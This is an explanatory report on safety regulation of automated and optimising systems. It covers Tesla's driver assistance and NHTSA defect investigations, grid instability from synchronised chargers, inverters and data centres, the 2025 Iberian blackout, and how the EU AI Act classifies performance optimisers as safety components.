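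All the function's checks for other people depended on the car's own detection. It skipped the full stop only when the system had detected nobody, but that included cases where the system had missed somebody. A full stop would have been most useful in those cases, because it gives a driver or a camera more time to notice someone they missed at first.

How much danger this added is uncertain. At 5.6 mph a car covers 2.5 metres a second and can stop quickly. The 15 months without a known crash are also mildly reassuring, but with fewer than 54,000 cars, a small increase in collisions might not have been detected. The car industry has separate standards for malfunctions (ISO 26262) and for hazards that arise without a malfunction (ISO 21448).

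### Whether driver assistance prevents crashes

Driver assistance can also save lives. In the Tempe simulation, Volvo's emergency braking did better than both Uber's software and its operator. In European tests, another Volvo with the same generation of technology avoided hitting an adult crossing its path at speeds up to 37 mph. The NTSB told the Senate after the Tempe crash that automated vehicles and collision avoidance could significantly reduce crashes, injuries and deaths, most of which it linked to human error.

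Most of this evidence concerns emergency braking, which has a safety function and acts only when a crash is near. It doesn't show that lane centring makes people safer, because lane centring works continuously and gives drivers a reason to relax. In cars with both, a fall in crashes could come from emergency braking even if lane centring made drivers less attentive.

Tesla says FSD requires a fully attentive driver at all times, which would make looking away a misuse of the product. This defence is reasonable when a few people ignore clear instructions, but weaker when the maker can foresee that many will. Tesla also publishes crash rates for its cars with and without Autopilot, usually as the distance driven per crash that sets off an airbag or similar protective device.

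Comparing those rates is difficult because people use driver assistance mostly where driving is easier. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in cities, with or without a given feature. If 90% of the miles driven with the feature are on motorways, the crash rate with it is 1.3 per million miles. If only 30% of the miles driven without it are on motorways, the rate without it is 3.1. The rate with the feature is 58% lower only because more of those miles were on motorways.

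Crash rates also depend on which crashes are counted. NHTSA found that only 18% of crashes reported to US police set off an airbag. A company that compared its airbag crashes alone with all police-reported crashes would therefore look more than five times safer than it was. Tesla's data can also miss severe crashes, for example when the impact breaks the car's antenna or there is no mobile signal.

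Tesla's large number of crash reports does not prove that its cars are more dangerous, because Tesla learns of many crashes automatically, while most other makers rely mainly on customers to report them. NHTSA therefore looked at how long each hazard was visible and whether an attentive driver could have avoided it, rather than basing its findings on a simple comparison of crash counts. Lambert's count of 236 crashes in a month doesn't prove it either, because the count comes without mileage. A fair comparison would match road type, weather, car and driver, and count every crash above the same severity.

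### NHTSA's power over defects

NHTSA investigated whether Tesla's Autopilot had a defect that created an "unreasonable risk to motor vehicle safety", in the words of a later NHTSA notice. It did not have to decide whether Tesla sold Autopilot for comfort or for safety. Whether a feature creates such a risk depends on how people use it as well as on its instructions. When NHTSA closed the investigation, it described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, which led to foreseeable misuse. A feature that people come to rely on for safety can therefore have a safety defect even though its maker never gave it that role.

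NHTSA does not judge whether a risk is unreasonable by the number of crashes alone. Tesla's rolling-stop function led to a recall with no known crashes. NHTSA closed an investigation of Actually Smart Summon, which lets owners move a parked car with a phone app, after reports of about 100 crashes. They happened at low speed, caused mostly minor damage and injured nobody, and Tesla had updated the software, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). This flexibility lets the regulator concentrate on serious harm, but carmakers have less certainty in advance than they would with a list of regulated purposes.

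The main weakness of NHTSA's power to act on defects is that it usually applies after people have started using the product. US carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA checks afterwards, as Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) explains. Tesla put its first Cybercabs, robotaxis without a steering wheel or pedals, into commercial service in Austin on 3 September 2026. NHTSA began examining Tesla's certification the same day, according to the agency's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026).

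Investigations also take time, and the Autopilot recall came 28 months after the investigation opened. Four of the 13 fatal frontal crashes happened between August 2022 and August 2023, when the investigation was already in its second year. NHTSA could not have known its conclusions from the start, but in an inquiry before sale, regulators might have asked how Tesla would keep drivers watching the road, before two million cars had the feature.

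The agency depends partly on reports from the companies it regulates. Tesla did not report a fatal FSD crash that happened in poor visibility in November 2023 until June 2024. Tesla began work on an update to the visibility software the day after it submitted the report. If it had reported the crash within a month, both the company and the regulator might have started work about six months earlier.

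Software updates shorten some of these delays, because a maker can change every car without calling it to a garage. Tesla planned to start disabling the rolling stops within weeks of its first meeting with NHTSA. But an update can add a hazard just as quickly, and Tesla had introduced the rolling stops through one. A check before sale would have missed them unless it also covered later changes.

After Tempe, the NTSB wanted more scrutiny of experimental systems before they reached public roads. Developers could already voluntarily send NHTSA an assessment of their own safety, but the agency did not issue approvals for these assessments. The NTSB recommended making them compulsory for anyone testing such a system, a proposal that NHTSA (2020) acknowledged in a letter. An assessment of Uber's car could have shown that, with Volvo's automatic braking switched off, nothing would stop the car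 if the software misjudged a pedestrian while the operator was looking away.

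## Power grids: devices that are harmless singly and hazardous together

A smart thermostat or car charger that shifts electricity use to a cheaper hour saves its owner money and usually helps the grid. But a million devices reacting to the same signal can change the grid's load (the power its customers draw) by more than a large power station produces. The best-documented cases involve fixed settings and timers, not machine learning.

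### Why a grid must balance every second

Power lines store almost no energy, so power stations must supply electricity at the moment customers use it. Most large generators contain heavy rotors that spin in step with the grid, whose frequency is 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. If customers draw more power than the stations supply, the extra energy comes from the rotors' motion, so they slow down and the frequency falls. If a large load suddenly disappears, the rotors speed up and the frequency rises.

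Voltage varies more from place to place. It depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and equipment such as motors and cables without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A long line carrying little power also tends to raise the voltage.

The wrong frequency can damage turbines, and too much voltage can damage insulation and electronics. Automatic switches called relays therefore disconnect generators, lines or customers when a reading passes a set limit. Each disconnection protects equipment but also changes the balance for everything still connected. If that pushes another reading past its limit, more equipment disconnects, and the cascade can end in a blackout.

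Blackouts mostly injure people indirectly. Home ventilators stop when their batteries run out, traffic lights go dark, and people who run petrol generators indoors can die of carbon monoxide poisoning. Telephone networks may also fail, leaving people unable to call an ambulance. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal disrupted railways, traffic signals and telecommunications across much of the peninsula, according to POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. How many people a blackout hurts depends heavily on how long it lasts and on the weather.

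### Half a million car chargers

If electricity becomes cheaper at midnight and 500,000 drivers have set their 7 kW chargers to wait until then, the load rises at midnight by 500,000 × 7 kW, or 3.5 GW. *Grid-related ancillary services*, an explanation from the German economics ministry (BMWi), gives 3 GW as the largest imbalance that Europe's interconnected grid can counter with its reserve.

On a smaller grid the frequency would fall faster. In the first moments, before any power station responds, it changes at the rate

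$$\frac{df}{dt}=-\frac{f\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

where $f$ is the frequency, $\Delta P$ is the extra load, and $E$ is the energy stored in the spinning rotors. With 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy, a plausible figure for a medium-sized country, the frequency falls by 0.58 Hz every second. It would reach 49 Hz, roughly where European grids start cutting off customers automatically, in 1.7 seconds.

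If each charger waits for a random time of up to ten minutes, about 833 start each second, and the load rises by 5.8 MW a second.

| Chargers start | Load added in the first second | Time to fall by 1 Hz if no power station responds |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | 3,500 MW | 1.7 seconds |
| Over 10 minutes | 5.8 MW | 45 seconds |
| Over 30 minutes | 1.9 MW | 79 seconds |

Power stations and batteries can respond within seconds, so in practice the frequency would hardly move in the slower cases. The chargers don't need to communicate with each other, because with so many independent random delays, the number starting in any one second would usually stay between about 775 and 890.

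Even with the delay, the grid has to supply the full 3.5 GW ten minutes after midnight, and the operator needs to have planned for it.

Better optimisation can make the problem worse. Drivers who set timers by hand would choose different start times, but optimisers using the same prices will tend to choose the same cheapest minute. Ignoring prices isn't always safer, though. Small solar installations can threaten the grid's stability by feeding in power regardless of demand, according to SMARD, a German electricity data site.

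### Germany's solar panels and the 50.2 Hz setting

A shared safety setting can synchronise devices as effectively as a shared price. Michael Döring of the consultancy Ecofys explained that rules introduced in Germany in 2005 and 2006 required generators on the low-voltage network to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. This was reasonable when solar power was negligible, because a high frequency means the grid has too much power, and switching off a few generators helps.

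By the first half of 2011, solar panels supplied more than 3.5% of Germany's electricity, according to FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz problem* (2011). The share could be far higher on a sunny afternoon. The German economics ministry compared the solar capacity at risk to that of 9 to 13 large power stations, well above the 3 GW reserve. A small surplus could therefore have become a large shortage within moments, even though every inverter (the device that connects solar panels to the grid) was operating as the rules required.

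Germany acted before a blackout occurred, with an ordinance that took effect in July 2012 and gave the industry three years to change existing solar installations. Grid operators had to carry out and pay for the work. By August 2014 they had retrofitted 200,000 installations, according to pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200,000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014). The work ran late because it involved grid operators, owners, installers and inverter manufacturers. Systems of 10 kW or less were exempt, which spared many households the trouble but left a large group of similar devices unchanged.

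Inverters now reduce their output in stages as the frequency rises, as European rules have required since 2018. Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that gradual reductions have already helped steady the frequency in some cases. The same kind of device that once threatened the grid can therefore help protect it if it is set differently. Choosing that setting in the factory would have cost far less than changing it at hundreds of thousands of sites.

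### Thermostats with the same schedule

Smart thermostats can synchronise heating across homes because many let a home cool at night and start warming it before people get up. *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (Lee and Zhang, Cornell University, 2022) examines how this could affect the grid as homes replace oil and gas boilers with electric heat pumps.

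A heating schedule that saves energy can raise the peak load on the grid. Suppose 100,000 homes each have a heat pump that draws 3 kW while running. If every home holds a steady temperature on a cold night, each pump might run half the time, at different moments, for a total load of about 150 MW. If all the homes cool overnight and start warming at 6 a.m., every pump runs at once and the load reaches 300 MW. The grid then needs twice as much capacity, even though each household has used less energy over the night.

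Lee and Zhang used data volunteered by Ecobee thermostat owners to study how people actually heat their homes, although the volunteers may not be typical. Lee told S&P Global (2022) that heating is particularly difficult because the load is highest when solar power is scarce.

The danger was mostly in the future. Discussing the study with Utility Dive, Zhang said, "I'm not saying we have this problem right now", because there were still relatively few heat pumps. The most direct effect of a higher peak is economic, since the grid needs more generating capacity and may burn more fossil fuel. But people would be at risk if the peak exceeded what the grid could supply on a very cold morning. Thermostats, which the EU's draft AI Act guidelines discuss along with grid forecasting, would then together affect people's safety in a way that no single household could see.

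### Data centres that leave the grid together

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, the grid in Virginia lost roughly 1,500 MW of data-centre load. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's large power grids, reconstructed the event in its *Incident Review*.

A device that protects a 230,000-volt line from lightning had failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic equipment disconnected the line, then repeatedly reconnected it to test whether the fault had cleared. This is normal practice, because many faults are brief. This sequence produced six faults in 82 seconds, each lasting 42 to 66 milliseconds. During the faults, local voltage fell to between 25% and 40% of normal.

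Data centres have batteries and generators to keep their computers running through such dips. Many of the sites also counted the dips. They typically switched to backup power after three within a minute and stayed on it until someone reconnected them by hand. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid and did not return for hours.

The grid's equipment had cleared every fault correctly and the data centres had kept their computers running, but neither system accounted for the other. In *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, a commentary in POWER Magazine, Shalin Savalia, an electrical engineer at Amazon Web Services, writes that "no individual setting was wrong". Companies had copied the same designs from site to site, so the sites disconnected together. He adds that moving to batteries costs a data centre almost nothing, while losing power to a rack of servers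 is very expensive. The effect on the grid wasn't part of the decision, much as an unwritten safety margin isn't part of an optimiser's goal.

The 2024 event did little harm. The frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and settled in about four minutes. The voltage rose to 107% of normal, and operators lowered it by switching off equipment that supplied reactive power. NERC reported no danger to reliability at the time, but warned that the risk would increase as data centres grew.

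On 22 July 2026 a single fault in the same region caused a much larger loss. PJM, which operates the grid serving Virginia and much of the eastern United States, says that 2,970 MW of data-centre load disconnected first. This raised the voltage, and another 1,099 MW disconnected in response. PJM's total load fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, a drop of almost 4%. Operators restored the balance within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. The second disconnection is more worrying than the first, because it was triggered by the data centres that had already disconnected.

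None of this required AI to control the grid, although AI is one reason for the growth in data centres. AI training creates another kind of synchronised load. Chips that train a large model often calculate and exchange data in step, so their power use can rise and fall together. Scientists from Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI warned in 2025 that such swings could "cause physical damage" to grid equipment, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

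### NERC's rules for large loads

NERC's first measures were voluntary. In May 2026 it issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), its most serious kind of alert, with seven actions for grid companies. These include collecting the settings of data centres' backup systems, studying how much load could be lost at once, and testing new sites before normal operation. Companies had to report their progress, but NERC could not penalise them for doing nothing. According to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), NERC issued the alert because sudden load losses and power swings were happening within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

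In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity in the United States, ordered NERC to write enforceable standards by the end of the year. The first set will not specify how large a dip data centres must withstand without disconnecting. PJM expects those requirements in 2027. On 16 November PJM (2026) filed its own proposal with FERC to keep data centres connected during ordinary disturbances. Patel (2026) reports in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* that NERC sent FERC a separate proposal that month.

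The draft standards classify data centres by size and connection, regardless of use. NERC, which already sorts the grid's control computers by how much of the grid they could affect, first proposed to cover sites of at least 20 MW connected at 60,000 volts or more. By October the threshold had risen to 50 MW at 100,000 volts, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). A size threshold is easy to apply but works less well against a collective hazard. Thirty-one sites of 49 MW each would fall below the limit, but together they could drop as much load as Virginia's data centres did in 2024.

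### The Iberian blackout

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The blackout affected more than 50 million people, some for as long as 16 hours, and was Europe's most severe in over 20 years. It is the hardest of these cases to classify because commercial decisions, plant settings and slow manual control all contributed.

A panel of 49 experts investigated the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal for ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes a combination of causes and no single root cause. In the half hour before the blackout, power on the grid swung back and forth twice. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but both measures raised the voltage.

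Most large wind and solar plants in Spain ran at a fixed power factor, as Spanish rules required, which meant that they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the local voltage. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, write this as

$$\Delta Q=\kappa\,\Delta P,\qquad \kappa=\tan(\arccos(\mathrm{pf}))$$

where $\Delta P$ is the fall in output, $\Delta Q$ is the fall in reactive power absorbed, and pf is the power factor. At a power factor of 0.98, $\kappa$ is about 0.2. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48 these plants cut their output by about 500 MW, so they absorbed about 100 megavars (the unit of reactive power) less just as the voltage was already rising.

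| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

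The generation lost near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power, so its loss raised the voltage further and helped trigger the next disconnections. The voltage on the nearby 400 kV line was 417.9 kV, within the usual European range of 380 to 420 kV. But many relays measured the voltage elsewhere, such as on the other side of a transformer, where it could already be too high. The panel also found that some relays acted at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and that some disconnected their plants instantly when a short delay might have let the peak pass.

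Spain's rules left little safety margin. They allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Several conventional power stations also provided less voltage control than they should have, and some of their settings appeared to be the manufacturers' defaults. Rooftop solar systems disconnected too, and operators could not see most of this happening.

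The last line of defence worked as designed but could not help. It disconnected customers when the frequency fell, which is the right response to a shortage of power. But this blackout began with excessively high voltage, and disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further.

The root causes ENTSO-E identified do not include AI or optimisation software, though responses to commercial signals may have contributed. The panel's report gives a rapid cut in solar output after prices turn negative as an example of behaviour that stresses the grid, according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). POWER Magazine also lists fast changes in output driven by market schedules among the weaknesses the blackout exposed. But this does not establish that a pricing algorithm ordered the 500 MW reduction, and some smaller plants reduced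 output or disconnected for reasons the panel could not determine.

EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) adds that market schedule changes at the top of the hour have contributed to power swings in the past. The panel traced the first swing that day to unstable power electronics in southern Spain, although it began at 12:03, just after the hour. EPRI, an American research institute, did the review for Iberdrola and Endesa, two power companies with a stake in who is blamed. Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, insists that it did not fail.

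More automation might have prevented the blackout. Spain could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, but staff had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and staff had no time to connect the rest. The panel recommends switching them automatically and making wind and solar plants respond to voltage. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the report's finding that more spinning rotors would not have kept the grid in step.

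### Britain's random delay for car chargers

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (UK government, 2021) require the remedy from the charger example in Britain. New home and workplace chargers must normally apply a random delay of up to 600 seconds. They must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely.

The rule partly solves a problem that the same regulations could create. Chargers come with default charging hours outside the weekday peaks, one of which ends at 10 p.m. If many owners kept similar defaults, their cars could all start charging when the peak ended. The random delay spreads out the start times, and drivers wait only five minutes longer on average.

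The delay does not make a charger a safety system. The regulations cover users' safety in a separate provision, and manufacturers do not have to show that each charger protects the grid. They only have to make it behave in a way that is harmless even when many chargers do the same. The rule applies whether someone bought the charger to save money or to help the grid, which avoids a difficult question about its intended purpose.

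A rule like this covers only the form of synchronisation its drafters foresaw. For example, a ten-minute delay would not stop chargers from disconnecting at the same voltage. The remote connection is also a weakness if an attacker or a faulty update can change many chargers at once. Germany's information security agency has raised a related concern about solar inverters, many of which come from China.

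There is little evidence on whether the British rule works. The UK government's *Electric vehicle smart charging process evaluation* found that manufacturers reported including the delay in only 54% of the new charge points they released in the second half of 2022, just after it became compulsory. A companion study, *Smart Charging Process Evaluation*, said the use of random delays and default off-peak hours appeared "immature". It found that people were more likely to ignore these functions than to override them. This is mildly encouraging for the delay, because a compliant charger applies it without the owner's help.

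OPSS's *Assessing compliance with the EVSCP regulations*, a study for the regulator that enforces the rule, lists the random delay among the difficulties in checking compliance, along with a lack of access to source code. If a charger waits 212 seconds in one test, the tester can't tell whether the delay was random or is the same for every charger of that model. Repeated tests on several chargers could reveal a pattern.

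Adoption figures also don't measure whether the grid is steadier. The government promised to review the policy's effects, according to an assessment by its independent Regulatory Policy Committee, *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021). A useful test would compare how sharply the load rises when the cheap-rate hours of popular tariffs begin in areas with many compliant chargers and in areas where most chargers are older.

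## How EU law sorts performance systems from safety components

The EU's AI Act, unlike Britain's rule on car chargers, bases the duties that apply to a system partly on its stated purpose. The heaviest duties, such as risk management and human oversight, apply to high-risk systems. When AI in a physical product or critical infrastructure is classed as high-risk, it is usually because it is a safety component. EU lawmakers redefined that term in July 2026 because they thought the old definition could cover more systems than the risks justified.

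The European Union's amending Regulation 2026/1744 also delayed the high-risk duties. They start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including infrastructure and employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. No regulator has enforced the duties yet, so any interpretation of the new definition has to rely on its wording and on official advice.

Most of that advice is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May, after missing a 2 February deadline, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Companies had until 23 July to suggest changes. In its blog post *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), the vendor Secure Privacy expected a final version by the end of the year, but the Commission does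 not appear to have adopted one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Intended purpose and safety components

The Act covers only AI systems, which it defines as machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A simple charging timer or the tank gauge at Buncefield would therefore fall outside the Act, however much harm it could do.

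Under Article 3(12), a system's intended purpose includes the context and conditions of use that the provider describes. A provider can't always avoid high-risk status with a vague description, because if it presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, the European Commission treats those uses as intended. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples promote it. Misuse falls outside the intended purpose by definition, even if the provider could have foreseen it.

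Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function (the purpose test) or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the "health and safety of persons or property" (the failure test). The original Act did not define a safety function. The amended definition limits the purpose test to components whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks, so the provider's description now decides whether a component meets that test.

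### The exception for performance systems

The European Union also added two paragraphs to Article 6. Under Article 6(1a), a system is not a safety component if it is "solely used for non-safety related aspects" of performance optimisation, convenience, automation or similar functions. Article 6(1b) overrides this exception for any system whose failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

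An optimiser without a safety function could be a safety component only under the definition's failure test. Article 6(1a) excludes it from the category, but Article 6(1b) includes it again if its failure would endanger people. Together, the two paragraphs can change the outcome under the definition only where a failure would damage property without endangering anyone.

| What an optimiser's failure would endanger | Under the definition alone | With Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) |
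|---|---|---|
| People | Safety component | Safety component |
| Only property | Safety component | Probably not a safety component |
| Neither | Not a safety component | Not a safety component |

For example, an energy optimiser could burn out the motors of an unstaffed pumping station. The definition mentions property, but Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety", without saying whose. A court could treat this as shorthand for the definition's full phrase, especially since recital 7, which explains this change, refers to property as well as people. But if Article 6(1b) included property, Article 6(1a) would never change the outcome, and courts usually avoid interpretations that leave a provision without effect. The literal reading, which excludes property, therefore seems stronger. Few cases are likely to depend on this question, because a fault that can destroy equipment can usually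 hurt someone nearby.

The article and the recital also differ on whether actual use matters. The recital covers systems "intended to solely fulfil" functions such as performance optimisation, so the provider's intentions matter. The article's words "solely used" suggest that the customer's behaviour matters too. Suppose operators start to use an optimiser's temperature forecast as their overheating alarm. The provider still intends the optimiser only to save energy, but the plant no longer uses it solely for that. A recital can help explain an article but can't override it, so the optimiser should lose the exception.

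Losing the exception would not by itself make the optimiser a safety component. It would still fail the purpose test, because the provider's stated purpose has not changed. It might meet the failure test, since a wrong forecast could now leave a reactor overheating without anyone noticing. But the provider has to classify the system before selling it, and may not yet know how operators will use it. Under Article 25, a customer takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. It is doubtful whether operators who gradually come to trust a forecast have changed the system's intended purpose.

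The phrase "non-safety related aspects" is also ambiguous. In the recital it limits only quality control, while in the article it seems to limit every function on the list. An optimiser that sets a furnace's temperature affects both the fuel bill and the risk of fire. The exception covers this optimiser if an aspect is non-safety related whenever the provider's aim is to save money, but not if the classification depends on the temperature's physical effects. The article's wording fits the physical reading better, because every function on the list already has an aim other than safety, so the phrase would add little if it referred to aims. Under either reading, the failure test still applies to the optimiser.

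### How the Commission applies the two tests

The European Commission compares the tests in a table, which in simplified form reads:

| | Purpose test | Failure test |
|---|---|---|
| What matters | What the provider intends the system to do | What happens if the system fails |
| Provider's control over the answer | High | Lower |
| Main evidence | Instructions, technical documentation and sales material | The system's design, the ways it can fail and the effects |

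Under the failure test, the Commission considers the product's hazards and how much the AI influences them. It counts wrong outputs, missed detections, false alarms, delays, loss of service and drift in accuracy as malfunctions, whether the cause is a software fault or something external, such as data in an unexpected format. An optimiser that runs without interruption can therefore malfunction if its predictions become inaccurate.

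The malfunction must also endanger someone or something in the context of the product, and a purely theoretical possibility is not enough. The Commission describes endangerment as "an increase in hazard". Its examples include putting a product into an unsafe state, keeping it there, and preventing a protective response. It excludes purely financial loss and inconvenience.

The Commission sets no threshold for the increase. An engineer could reasonably argue that an optimiser endangers people if its errors cause ten times as many demands on a reactor's shutdown system. A provider could reply that the separate shutdown system makes an accident too unlikely to count. The wording allows both readings, and the choice between them could decide whether many industrial optimisers are safety components.

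*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, also concludes that systems aimed solely at efficiency or convenience may be safety components if their malfunction could create a hazard. The Commission gives several examples.

| System | Provider's aim | Possible result of failure | Safety component? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combustion control in a household gas appliance | Save energy | Carbon monoxide, explosion or fire | Yes, if the product's design allows this result |
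| Heating schedule based on household habits | Save energy | Discomfort or higher bills | No |
| Lift door control | Efficient operation | Doors injure someone | Possibly |
| Lane assistance | Better driving experience | Car steers into a collision | Possibly |
| Targeted crop spraying | Use chemicals efficiently | Chemicals reach people nearby | Possibly |
| Learning thermostat | Comfort and lower energy use | Usually discomfort or higher bills | Usually not |

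The gas appliance and the heating schedule have the same commercial aim but are classified differently, so the Commission does not exempt a system just because it saves energy. The classification also depends on the gas appliance's design. An independent device that shut off the gas whenever combustion became dangerous might take the AI out of the category. That would be reasonable if the device worked reliably and shared no parts with the AI, but the Commission states neither requirement.

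The Commission says that most AI in smart home appliances will not be a safety component, but that this can depend on the product's design and foreseeable conditions of use, particularly where children or vulnerable people are involved. Some thermostats could therefore be exceptions. A thermostat that turns the heating off for a night would usually cause discomfort, but in a frail person's home during a cold spell it could cause serious illness.

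### When an optimiser does what it was built to do

Many of the hazards in chemical plants, hot-water systems and cars involve systems that work as designed. It is uncertain whether the words "failure or malfunctioning" cover these hazards.

Ordinary language supports a narrow reading of "failure". A controller that keeps a reactor at 88 °C because its owner asked for maximum output within a 90 °C limit has not failed. The car industry also distinguishes failure from harmful normal operation, with separate safety standards for each. If lawmakers had wanted to cover harmful normal operation, they could have written "the operation of which endangers" people. They also amended the Act to stop the safety component category from growing too large, so a court might hesitate to expand it again by treating every harmful result as a failure.

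The European Commission's list of malfunctions can support a broader reading because it includes incorrect outputs, and an output can be correct for the provider's goal but wrong for the safe use of the product. The spraying example supports this reading most strongly. Its hazard is that the AI does not adequately account for people nearby, which could easily happen because its designers never gave it that task. Such a system would be working as designed, yet the Commission would consider it under the failure test. The Act's original recitals also support a broad reading, since lawmakers wanted to prevent risks that a product as a whole may create because of its digital components.

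The narrow reading is probably more likely to succeed for a system that meets a clear specification, because it fits the ordinary meaning of both words. The spraying example suggests an exception where the specification omits an obvious danger. A court might accept that exception for people standing in a field but find it harder to apply to an unwritten safety margin.

The disagreement has less practical effect because the failure test is hypothetical. A regulator only needs to show that a failure would endanger someone, not that one will occur. The reactor's controller could overheat the reactor if it failed, so it could qualify as a safety component even if it is more likely to cause harm by working as intended and running the reactor close to its limit. Once a system is classed as high-risk, the Act's risk-management duties also cover foreseeable risks from its intended use. The gap in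 the Act's coverage is therefore largest for systems that can cause harm when they work as intended but would cause little if they failed.

### The condition of a third-party check

A safety component in a product is high-risk only if the product comes under one of the EU safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act and requires third-party conformity assessment, a check involving an outside body before the product goes on sale. The same condition applies to an AI system that is itself a regulated product.

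EU product laws share a set of assessment procedures called modules. In module A, which is for simple, low-risk products, the manufacturer does all the checking. Most of the others involve a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to assess products. Some laws, including those on toys and machinery, let manufacturers of certain riskier products use module A only if they follow officially recognised technical standards, called harmonised standards.

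The European Commission treats these products as requiring third-party assessment even when a manufacturer uses that option. Otherwise a manufacturer could change an AI system's classification just by choosing a different procedure. The law firm Osborne Clarke expects this interpretation to cover more AI than businesses may have assumed (*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026).

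The amended Act still lets manufacturers check their own products, but only if they apply standards or official specifications covering all the Act's technical requirements for high-risk AI. European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated) reports that only one harmonised AI standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. Self-checking will therefore be of little use until more standards are ready.

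Under Article 6(1c), a product does not meet the condition for high-risk status if it needs an outside check solely because of risks other than health and safety, such as radio interference. This matters for smart home devices because the EU's radio equipment law lets manufacturers assess electrical safety themselves. A wireless thermostat whose failure might endanger a vulnerable person could therefore be a safety component without being high-risk.

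Plant-wide optimisers are harder to fit into these rules. The Act can cover software sold separately or as a remote service, but only if it is part of a regulated product. A pressure vessel is a regulated product, but a chemical plant is a site containing many of them. If an optimiser sends temperature targets to the whole plant, it is unclear which product, if any, it is part of. A provider could argue that it is part of none, even though it influences every vessel on the site.

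### Vehicles and machinery

Lane assistance can be high-risk under the AI Act, but its manufacturer's main duties come from vehicle approval law. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections, and vehicle laws are in Section B. The Act's classification rule applies to Section B products, but its main requirements for high-risk AI apply only through the laws for each sector.

In July 2026 the European Union also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, to avoid overlapping rules for machines that contain AI. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, another law firm's summary, explains that the Commission must now add the relevant AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, with effect from 2 August 2028. These requirements must give a level of protection consistent with the AI Act's. Manufacturers will have one main law to follow, but how well it protects people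 will depend on requirements the Commission has not yet written.

The move also left it unclear whether Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b), which contain the exception for performance systems and the override for dangerous failures, apply to Section B products. They probably do, because they help to interpret Article 6(1), which is on the Act's list of provisions that apply to those products. The list omits Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b), so a strict reading would exclude them. But it also omits Article 3, which defines a safety component, and nobody could apply Article 6(1) without that definition.

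### Critical infrastructure

AI can also become high-risk through Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. One entry covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The AI doesn't need to be part of a regulated product, so this entry could cover plant-wide software. But chemical plants as such are not on the list, and the draft excludes oil from the gas category, so a petrol depot such as Buncefield would not qualify.

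The European Commission interprets this entry much more narrowly than the rules for products. In its view, an AI system qualifies only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity and performs one of six protective functions, such as detecting danger, preventing harm or limiting damage. The Commission expressly excludes tools that optimise cost or efficiency without providing that protection, and it advises providers to consider whether a backup system could prevent the harm.

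The operator must also be a critical entity, meaning that a national government has designated it under a separate EU law on resilience. The same software could therefore be high-risk at one electricity company and not at another. A provider may not know which customers are critical entities, because customers don't have to disclose it. The Commission suggests that providers could comply anyway, or that customers could require compliance in their contracts.

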